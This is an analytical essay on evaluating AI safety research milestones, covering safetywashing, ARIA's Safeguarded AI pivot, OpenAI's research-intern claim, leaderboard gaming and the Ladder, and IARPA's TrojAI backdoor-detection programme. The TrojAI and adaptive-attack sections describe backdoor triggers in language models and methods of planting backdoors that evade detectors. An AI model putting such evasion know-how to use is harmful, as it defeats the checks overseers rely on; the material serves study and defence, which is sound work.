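Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. Their name for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains became the paper's title. Their method had three steps:

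1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

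For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
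| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Suppose a funder gives a team 18 months to raise a chatbot's TruthfulQA score by 15 points. If the team switches to a better model halfway through, as most teams sensibly would, it may pass whether or not its own method works. A pass is then about as likely if the method fails as if it works, so passing is little evidence that the method works (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

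Progress elsewhere can also make a good team miss its milestone. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a team might halve it on an old model, move to a new one, and end up with a worse score than it started with.

It is hard to predict which benchmarks have this problem. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions and a version with the ambiguity removed. The correlation was −0.37 on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on the unambiguous version. BBQ includes the unambiguous version as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety metric.

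Even the choice of formula can matter. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model always has the same confidence, this works out as

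Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. In an invented example, model A is right 90% of the time but always 80% confident, so it scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Model B is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, so it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model A wins easily even though only model B is perfectly calibrated.

Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. They note that the Brier score may still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then changes little.

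Safety research on these benchmarks may still be useful despite the correlations. A new method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and comparing the same model's TruthfulQA scores with and without the method might show this. The 26 models also ranged from very small to fairly large, and capability probably predicts safety scores less well among models of similar size. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

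Later work gives another reason to distrust safety benchmarks that track capability. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but may be less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. A benchmark that mainly tracks capability would rank GPT-5 as safer.

### How AI progress overtook ARIA's plan

ARIA, the British research funder, tried to allow for progress made elsewhere in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to keep a powerful AI system in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for example to balance an electricity grid. Technical Area 2 of the programme covered the machine learning.

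ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, set four objectives for this work:

- AI that helps experts build mathematical models of the real world.
- AI that reasons consistently from those models.
- AI that checks whether a plan is safe according to them.
- Control systems that perform a task safely and switch to a backup when the safety check fails.

ARIA admitted that it didn't yet know which approaches would work best, and said the research was meant to find out. It offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It warned that it might not fund any of them in the next phase.

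The competition for the main award, £18 million for a single non-profit organisation, opened on 25 June 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for this phase, required applicants to propose quantitative metrics for each of the four objectives and establish baselines using off-the-shelf tools. They also had to forecast how their own work would change results on these metrics over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Applicants would suggest the first milestones and agree on them with ARIA at the start of the project.

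These are good questions, but the answers would have been hard to use. Suppose a team measured how many of 100 safety properties of a grid controller AI could prove, and off-the-shelf tools could prove 20. The team might forecast that general progress would raise that number to 40 by the end of 2027 and that its own work would raise it further, to 80. If general progress raised it to 75, the team could meet its milestone by adding only 5 points. If general progress stalled at 20, the team could add 50 points and still fail. A funder could avoid this by testing off-the-shelf tools again at the review, but then the team would not know in advance what score it needed.

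ARIA stopped the selection before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Programme Director David Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected when he designed the programme. Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by the evaluation group METR. He now expected that many of the capabilities Technical Area 2 was meant to develop would arrive soon by default.

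Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and its chief executive agreed. Dalrymple doesn't give a date for the decision, but he recalls that it came close to the application deadline of 1 October, only 14 weeks after the competition opened.

Events overtook the plan for the £18 million award before any team had received the money or ARIA had settled any milestones, so there were no milestones to game. We also can't tell from this case how well the requested forecasts would have worked. Dalrymple's view that the capabilities would arrive by default was itself a forecast, and he applied it only to "many" of them, so a dedicated team might still have had to develop some.

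The cancellation did undermine some milestones elsewhere in the programme. ARIA's timetable required two groups of software teams to get the Technical Area 2 team to approve their requirements in May 2026, and to hand their code over to that team for maintenance in 2027. After the cancellation there was no such team, so the software teams could not have met those milestones as written, however good their work was.

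ARIA published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA made the change because of the pace of AI progress and because timely international agreement on the original safety approach had become less likely. The pace of progress led ARIA to move the £18 million to tools that help people and AI agents write and check mathematical proofs about software and other systems. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

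The second reason would have mattered even if AI had progressed exactly as Dalrymple expected. The original programme was partly meant to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind mathematical safety checks, a goal ARIA had come to consider less achievable. A team could have built a convincing demonstration on time and still done little to advance that goal.

Ammann, now the Programme Director, writes that ARIA will keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This should prevent the programme from working towards a target the rest of the field has already passed. It also makes the programme harder to hold to account, because the people who run it can change what counts as ambitious.

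### Public targets without an agreed test

AI companies also announce research targets, though usually no funder will withdraw money if they miss one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Two reasonable people could look at the same results in 2027 and disagree about whether Anthropic had met Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by then. "Most" depends on the total number of problems, including those nobody has noticed. If researchers know of 20 problems in a model and their tools detect 15, the tools have detected 75% of the known problems. If the model has another 80 unnoticed problems, they have detected only 15% of the total. It is also unclear whether "reliably" limits false alarms. Without a limit, a tool could detect every problem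 by raising an alarm about everything. The date could mean the beginning or the end of 2027. This vagueness is understandable because Amodei was describing an ambition.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He added that the company might totally fail to meet this goal. The target has already come due, but there was no agreed test for what counted as an intern.

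OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was somewhat more specific before the deadline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him describing the intern as a system that could take on tasks that would take a person a few days.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The time horizon matches Pachocki's earlier description. The definition omits the chips that Altman had mentioned, which seems harmless because the number of chips is a poor measure of how good a research assistant is.

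OpenAI published several kinds of evidence:

- **Spending.** The median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 worth of computing a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each.
- **Running time.** Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
- **Experiments.** The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power.
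- **Success rates.** Between January and July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

Only the success rates are directly relevant to OpenAI's definition. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full agent-workday to the total, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the 3.1 figure as days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully described it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

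To calculate the success rates, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Well-defined tasks are more likely to have a clear outcome, so the rates may overstate how well agents do on less well-defined tasks. The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate, or start delegating harder ones, which would lower it. Comparing tasks of similar length only partly corrects for this.

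OpenAI acknowledged that some of its data was easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with the metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The article suggested watching whether better models arrive faster than before.

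The agents had clearly become much more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but whether they amounted to an intern depended on the definition. Even before the deadline, one of the company's researchers considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns, according to the headline of Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*. By that standard, OpenAI reached its target early. If an intern has to work for several days without correction, the intervention rate on much shorter tasks suggests that OpenAI may have missed the target. Human interns also need plenty of correction, so neither reading is obviously right.

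### Whether closing loopholes makes a milestone more arbitrary

OpenAI could have written a stricter target, such as "complete 70% of 50 preselected three-day tasks with no more than one intervention each". This would have left much less room for argument in September 2026. But nobody could have explained why the threshold should be 70% or why the limit should be one intervention. One might conclude that a funder can make a milestone harder to game only by making it more arbitrary.

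That isn't true in general. When a funder adds a condition to a milestone, the likelihood ratio for a pass changes like this:

new ratio = old ratio × (A ÷ B)

The new condition makes a pass better evidence of progress if, among teams that already pass, those that have made progress are more likely to meet it than those that haven't.

Suppose a funder wants researchers to understand how models work internally, and its milestone is to find 70% of the flaws planted in a model. In this invented example, 80% of teams with progress would pass and so would 60% of teams without, because clever prompting can find many of the flaws. The funder considers three extra conditions:

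| Condition | Pass rate with progress | Pass rate without | Multiplier after a pass | Multiplier after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| No prompting, internals only | 60% | 6% | 10 | 0.43 |
| At least 32,000 SAE latents | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Only the method named in the proposal | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 1.14 |

Banning prompts makes both a pass and a fail more informative, because it blocks the shortcut while still letting most of the good teams pass. Requiring a certain number of latents excludes half of the good teams and half of the teams using the shortcut. A pass is then no stronger as evidence than before, and a fail is much weaker, so the milestone is more arbitrary but no harder to game. Requiring the original method is even worse, because the teams that learned the most are the most likely to have changed their minds about it, so a pass becomes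 weak evidence against progress.

Tighter wording therefore helps when the funder knows which conditions matter. A minimum perplexity would have improved DARPA's 1,000-word speech target because perplexity reflects how difficult the task really is. But some tests in SWE-bench Verified required a fix to be written in one particular way, which mostly served to exclude good solutions. In a preparadigmatic field, a funder often can't tell in advance which conditions matter, and it will be tempted to choose ones that are easy to check, such as the number of latents. The trade-off is therefore often real in such fields, but it comes from ignorance about the goal, not from precision itself.

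ARIA's new programme is an interesting test because a mathematical proof leaves about as few loopholes as possible. Dalrymple wants teams to produce software with proofs that a small, trusted program can check. An AI system can pass an ordinary software test by handling only the cases in the test, but a valid proof has to cover every case. He therefore expects proofs to be much harder to cheat.

A proof establishes only that software meets its specification. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of the programme develops ways for people to examine these. Suppose a team proves that a firewall never lets through traffic that its rules forbid. If the rules fail to forbid a connection that attackers can use, the proof is correct but the network is still exposed. A milestone of "ten verified components" would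 be nearly impossible to fake, but whether it made anybody safer would depend on how well people had written the specifications.

A very precise milestone may also go out of date sooner. A contract that names a particular model, set of tools and baseline leaves little room for argument, but each of these can become obsolete during a two-year project. A milestone such as "do better than the best available tools" stays relevant for longer, but it is harder to agree on whether it has been met.

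### The case for using an imperfect number

A funder that waits for a perfect metric may never get one, and it must still decide which projects to continue in the meantime. Without numbers, it may favour whoever is most famous or persuasive. Its judgement will also be harder to correct, because nobody can point to a prediction that failed.

Thermometry supports this argument. Mercury thermometers gave numbers, and without those Regnault could not have discovered that the thermometers disagreed. A vague impression of warmth would have been much harder to refute. DARPA's 1,000-word target had serious gaps, but its results were definite enough for Jelinek's group to show what the target had failed to measure.

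The ARIA case also gives it some support. METR's measurements are an imperfect guide to whether AI can build mathematical models of a power grid. But partly because of them, Dalrymple decided his expectations were out of date, and ARIA then avoided committing £18 million to a plan he no longer believed in. Nobody's funding depended on METR's score reaching a particular value, so the teams applying to ARIA had little reason to inflate it.

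OpenAI's deadline was useful in a similar way. The company published its intervention rate and described the limits of its data, and critics used both to question its conclusion. It might have published the same information without a deadline, since it also says companies should have to report their progress publicly. Still, outsiders know when to ask what happened if a promise has a date, and a vague ambition to "accelerate research" would have been hard to check.

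A poor metric can also push a field in the wrong direction. Ren and colleagues quote the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that benchmarks shape a field "for better or worse", and their results show how a benchmark can do so for the worse. If funders reward TruthfulQA scores, researchers will compete to raise them, and much of the easiest improvement will come from using more capable models. Ren and colleagues don't recommend abandoning safety benchmarks, but they want the designers of new ones to report the correlation with general capability, so that anyone using a score can see how much of it might come from capability.

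## Tests that are harder to game

The simplest way to stop a team from fitting its work to a test is to hide the test. A contract can still state the metric and the threshold without revealing the questions. Epoch AI kept 20 of its hardest mathematics problems from OpenAI for this reason. A team can't train on the answers to hidden questions, but it can still practise on similar questions.

A funder could also hide the metric itself. Manheim argues that this works when people understand the goal, because they then work on whatever they think is most likely to earn a reward. If they don't understand the goal, the rewards look arbitrary and don't motivate them. This is a serious drawback in a preparadigmatic field, where researchers may disagree about the goal.

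Secret metrics also become known over time. People work out what a funder is measuring from who gets rewarded, and a programme manager whose reputation depends on the results has a reason to drop hints. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do when they write new exams each year.

A new test may be harder or easier than the old one, as happened when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set. A funder can allow for this by running the same reference model on both tests. If the reference model's score falls from 70% to 60%, a team's fall from 80% to 70% is probably because the new test is harder.

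### How the Ladder limits what scores reveal

Even a hidden test reveals a little about its answers each time a team sees a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a test with yes/no answers that requires no skill at all:

1. Submit many answer sheets filled in at random.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the sheets you kept.

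Each of these sheets is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the vote adds up their small advantages. On a test with 4,000 questions, 1,000 random sheets should raise the final score to about 61%. On any other questions, the final sheet would still score 50%.

Besides using separate data for its final rankings, Kaggle limits how often people can submit. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is to reveal less:

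1. The organiser sets a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. A team submits an entry, and the organiser's computer scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the team's displayed best by more than the margin, the leaderboard displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard displays the old best again.

A team that scores 70.2, 70.9, 71.3 and 70.6 would see 70, 70, 71 and 71. It would learn that its second and fourth entries were not clear improvements, but not how close they came.

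With a margin of one point, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits, so the team learns very little from most entries. The random-sheet attack also stops producing useful feedback, because each sheet that sets a new best makes the next one harder to find.

If k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions, the errors grow roughly as follows:

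ordinary leaderboard under attack: √(k ÷ n)

Ladder, at worst: (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first error by 10 and the second by only about 1.13.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes, though. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the best displayed score is within about 22 points of the true score, with 95% confidence and the best choice of margin. Halving that bound would take roughly eight times as many questions. The Ladder did better in their simulations, where its error under an adapted version of the attack was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random answer sheets.

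The simulations used a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. A new entry has to beat the old one by about one standard error of the difference between them, calculated question by question. Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did little harm there, although there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

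The Ladder's main drawback for a research team is that it hides small improvements. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a team that gains half a point at a time might go months without useful feedback. The Ladder also gives no protection if the questions leak, and people can get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A funder can prevent extra accounts more easily than a public website can, because it knows who its performers are.

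Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a test only to check whether their latest method clearly beats their previous best. This could help explain why years of tuning did less damage to image benchmarks than many feared.

### Independent evaluators in TrojAI

A funder can also have somebody else run the test, as DARPA did with its speech evaluations after 1984. A more recent example is TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in AI models. It began in 2020 with money from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For example, a small pattern on a stop sign might make an image classifier mistake the sign for a different one.

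Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe more than 20 rounds. They began with image classifiers and moved on to language, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They usually divided it into three sets:

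- **Training set.** NIST published these models so that teams could develop their detectors.
- **Test set.** NIST kept these models hidden and used them to score the detectors. Teams could submit about every 12 hours.
- **Holdout set.** NIST also hid these models, and used them to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

Teams submitted packaged software, which NIST ran on isolated machines with no internet access. The evaluators withheld the test models from the teams because people could have inspected the models by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors.

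The hidden sets exposed some overfitting. In the fourth round, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training set and better on the hidden ones. The teams that the evaluators examined in that round did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently revealed little about the test set.

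These tests took a lot of computing and labor. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the official rounds, and even the simpler ones took 5 to 10 hours each on a high-end chip. Teams had to make research code run without supervision, and could wait through several rounds of uploads before finding a fault. Language models cost so much more to build that one round had only 12 in its test set.

### How TrojAI changed its metric

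Each detector gave the probability that a model had a backdoor, and TrojAI at first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy. The penalty for each model is

−ln(probability given to the correct answer)

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was 0.345, or half of that, which is a convenient number but has no obvious connection to how many missed backdoors an intelligence agency could tolerate.

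A detector that is right about 90 models out of 100 and always 99.9% sure would score 0.69, no better than guessing, because each of its ten mistakes carries a penalty of 6.9. If its designers limited every answer to between 10% and 90%, it would score 0.33 and pass, while still identifying the same models correctly.

Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to limit their probabilities like this and spent significant time adjusting them. The practice doesn't help anyone find a backdoor, though it is defensible, because a detector that is wrong one time in ten shouldn't assign its answers a probability of 99.9%.

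TrojAI later made the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, its main metric. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Limiting the probabilities no longer improves the result, because AUC depends only on their order. But a detector could give every clean model a 98% probability of being backdoored and every backdoored model 99%, and still have a perfect AUC. Someone checking a single model would also need to know which scores should count as backdoored.

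### What the detectors relied on

Independent testing did not stop detectors from exploiting peculiarities that the training and test models shared. One method classified models by their internal weights. Its AUC was 0.96 in the tenth round but only 0.52 in the thirteenth, although both rounds were about object detection. The tenth round used two model designs and one dataset, which favoured this kind of method. The thirteenth used more varied models, and the best detector from another team reached 0.93 in that round.

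In the tenth round, the weights method would have met a milestone of "AUC of 0.95 on object detection". It did separate the hidden models, but meeting the milestone would have been poor evidence that the method could find backdoors in general.

The evaluators found similar problems in other rounds. In the tenth round, the better detectors correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of the others. This is a correlation, so the number of passes may not be the cause. When the evaluators ran detectors from three early image rounds on each other's models, some did well only on models from the round their teams had built them for. One group's detectors worked more broadly with each round, which suggests that varying the test gave teams a reason to find more general methods.

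The language-model rounds show that a perfect score may apply only to a narrow set of cases. In the round with 12 test models, four teams had detectors with an AUC of 1. If half of the models had backdoors, random guessing would achieve this about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But NIST had included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Such triggers could still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times.

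This did not happen everywhere. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers typically lowered a detector's AUC by less than 0.05, but in a later language-model round, no detector reached an AUC of 0.6.

TrojAI responded to overfitting by publishing fewer training models. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean model and one with a backdoor, so they had little to fit their methods to. This is probably a better test of whether a method works on an unfamiliar model, but it also makes the research harder, and a promising method that needs more examples might fail.

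### Evaluation by opponents

A hidden test is still fixed, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and look for a way round it. Researchers have had to deal with this for years in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer.

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker starts after the defenders have fully specified their method and may use everything known about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that any proposed defence must include an attempt at such an attack. It also recommends scoring the defence on each image against the attack that works best on that image. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The model is 50% accurate against either attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them will always succeed.

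This approach stops a team from passing by blocking only the attacks it already knows about, but a good enough attacker is hard to find. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and have to be carefully tailored to each defence.

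Even honest designers who have spent a year building a defence are badly placed to find its remaining weaknesses, because they have probably already fixed every one they could think of. A funder would do better to pay a separate team for successful attacks.

Surviving an attack is stronger evidence that a defence is sound when the attackers are more skilled. Suppose 30% of proposed defences are sound and nobody can break those. If the attackers break 90% of the unsound ones, survival multiplies the odds that a defence is sound by 10 and raises the funder's confidence from 30% to 81%. If they break only 30% of the unsound ones, survival multiplies the odds by 1.4 and raises confidence to 38%. A successful attack within the agreed rules proves that the defence is unsound, even if the attackers are mediocre.

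The performer and the funder have to agree on what the attackers may do, and a performer can game the test by negotiating narrow rules. They also have to decide when the contest ends. The attackers need another turn whenever the performer repairs its defence, so the last attack should be on the final version.

Adaptive attacks were already the standard way to judge these defences by 2020, and the TrojAI report shows that the underlying problem remains. Reese and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" pattern in which adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb. They favour more work on certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee settles whether any attack of a specified kind can succeed, but it doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

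TrojAI's own rounds mostly used triggers that the evaluators had not designed to defeat a particular detector. Many of the most successful detectors worked backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger, but researchers in one of the participating teams developed a way to plant backdoors that evaded this kind of search. A detector could therefore do well on NIST's hidden models and still fail against someone who knew how it worked.

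### Planted answers

TrojAI's evaluators planted the backdoors themselves, so a team couldn't pass by interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favour. But as in *AuditBench*, the results depended on how the evaluators planted them.

In one of TrojAI's follow-up studies, the evaluators used simple classifiers to detect when a language model's backdoor was active. The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.998 when the model had been taught to give its malicious response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point.

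Planting trojans also leaves some doubt about whether the other models are clean. TrojAI found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", for example when a model learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flags the model, the scoring counts a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real weakness. A team that taught its detector to ignore natural weaknesses would score better but might make the detector less useful.

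Evaluators also make mistakes. In the fifth round, some models labelled clean had backdoors, and the evaluators left that round out of their later analysis.

### Several metrics at once

If a team can inflate one metric, a funder can require gains on two. Suppose a month of real research raises both metrics by 1 point, while a month of gaming raises only one of them, by 1.5 points. A team can then gain 1.5 points on a single metric faster by gaming it, which takes one month, than by doing research, which takes a month and a half. Gaining 1.5 points on both metrics takes two months of gaming but still only a month and a half of research.

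This protection disappears if the team finds a trick that raises both metrics at once. Switching to a more capable model can raise scores on many safety benchmarks this way. The number of metrics therefore matters less than whether the same shortcut works on several of them. Manheim adds that combining metrics makes gaming harder for participants but also makes it harder for designers to foresee how participants will do it.

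TrojAI's metric for removing backdoors is a good example. A program that removes a backdoor could easily ruin the model in the process, so the evaluators combined two measures:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

For a clean model, which has no trigger to remove, the first term is 1. The formula penalised at least one bad solution. In a round on language models, one entry reduced the trigger's success rate to 40.5%, the lowest of the seven entries on the leaderboard. But the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The entry's fidelity was only 0.30.

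The formula also rewards a program for doing nothing. The averages on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors. A program that returned every model unchanged would score 0 on those 12 and 1 on the other nine, for an average fidelity of 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored less than that, and the best scored 0.52. A program that removed no backdoors would therefore have met a milestone of "fidelity above 0.4".

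The leaderboard also listed the separate measures, so people could see what made up each score. A funder could avoid the problem by setting one threshold for backdoored models and another for clean ones, and would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up to remove a backdoor. The formula hides that decision by scoring a halved backdoor success rate with no loss of accuracy the same as complete removal with half the accuracy lost.

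Manheim suggests two further ways to make a combination of metrics harder to exploit. The funder can draw the weights at random, or announce in advance that it may discard some metrics after seeing the results. A team that has inflated one metric then can't be sure that metric will count. Both approaches can seem unfair to a team that loses its funding, and random weights may favour the least important metric. Manheim recommends a transparent process and an outside decision-maker for choices made after seeing the results.

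### When the metric itself is wrong

Hidden questions and independent evaluators can't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. Running SAEBench on a secure government computer, for example, wouldn't remove the faults that Chanin found in its scores.

A more secure test helps more when gaming accounts for more of the passes by teams without progress. In the earlier example of a gamed test, 90% of teams with progress and 60% of teams without it pass, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 50 of those 60 percentage points come from gaming, a secure test lowers the pass rate for teams without progress to 10% and raises the ratio to 9. If only 10 points come from gaming and the other 50 come from a poor link between the metric and the goal, the ratio rises only to 1.8.

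To tell these cases apart, a funder needs evidence from outside the test, such as whether a backdoor detector finds flaws that nobody planted. Making the test more secure doesn't provide this evidence, and preparadigmatic fields have little of it. Secrecy can also make a bad metric harder to recognise. OpenAI's engineers could read the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which is how they discovered that many of its problems were faulty. Outsiders can't do that while the tests are secret. Publishing each test once it is no longer in use would let them look for faults, although by then a faulty test may already have led the funder to stop some projects.

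## Reviews that do not rest on a fixed number

A funder without a good metric can still hold reviews. It can change the milestones as the work goes on, let an expert manager decide, ask what the team has learned, or support a researcher for so long that early results hardly matter. All of these replace the fixed number with somebody's judgement, which has its own faults.

### Milestones that change during the project

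ARPA-E revises milestones routinely. Every quarter, its programme managers rate each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed an important go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The data came from Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who collected it at the agency. The true share is probably higher, because staff did not always record a change to a milestone's target or date. The average project also gained half a year and $0.2 million.

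At ARPA-E, missing a go/no-go milestone rarely ended a project. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, but the agency ended only 25 of 440 (6%) early. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter. If that chance is the same after a second red quarter, a rule that stopped every project after two in a row would end about a third of them just before their ratings improved. ARPA-E has no such rule, and the National Academies point out that one might force it to stop a team whose lead researcher had been ill for a few months.

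A project's rating can go from red to green because the team solved its problem or because the manager dropped the milestone, so a better rating doesn't necessarily mean better work. According to the National Academies, to distinguish the two, ARPA-E would have to record why it changed each milestone and find comparable projects to serve as a control group.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treats staff as having options to expand a project's budget or timeline, reduce either, or abandon the project. Staff changed timelines especially often, and they responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. A natural explanation is that staff correctly identified the weaker projects, but the cuts were not random and may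 themselves have reduced output, for example if a team unexpectedly lost the last six months in which it would have written a paper.

Whether revising a target helps depends on why the manager lowers it. In the earlier example, a funder that uses the sound test keeps 24 of its 30 good projects and 7 of its 70 bad ones. If the manager lowers the target for half of the teams that miss it, the funder keeps 27 good projects and about 38 bad ones. Suppose instead that the manager can usually tell a good team with an unrealistic target from a team with nothing to show, and lowers the target for half of the good teams that miss but only a tenth of the bad ones. The funder then keeps the same 27 good projects and only 13 bad ones.

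ARPA-E's managers may also make later milestones harder when a team meets the early ones easily. This keeps the project ambitious but also gives teams a reason to hold results back (the ratchet effect).

### Leaving the decision to an expert

ARPA-E's managers have similar freedom when they choose projects. Outside reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 5, and the manager may ignore the scores. In their 2024 study of 1,216 proposals, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which projects each programme would have funded if it had taken those with the highest average scores. That rule would have excluded 55% of the 165 finished projects they examined.

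Choosing at random would have produced a figure closer to 69%, so the managers did give the scores some weight. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average, managers tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative".

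The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. In two of 15 comparisons, projects that ranked low on their worst review did significantly worse. One of these differences was significant only at the 10% level, where 15 independent comparisons would produce one or two false positives on average.

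However, the study was too small to rule out fairly large differences. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Only 45% of all projects produced a publication, so a 20-point disadvantage would be serious.

Even if the two groups really performed equally well, this wouldn't prove the managers had good judgement. They may have spotted merit that the reviewers missed, or neither managers nor reviewers may have been able to predict much. To find out, someone would have to know how the high-scoring proposals the managers rejected would have turned out.

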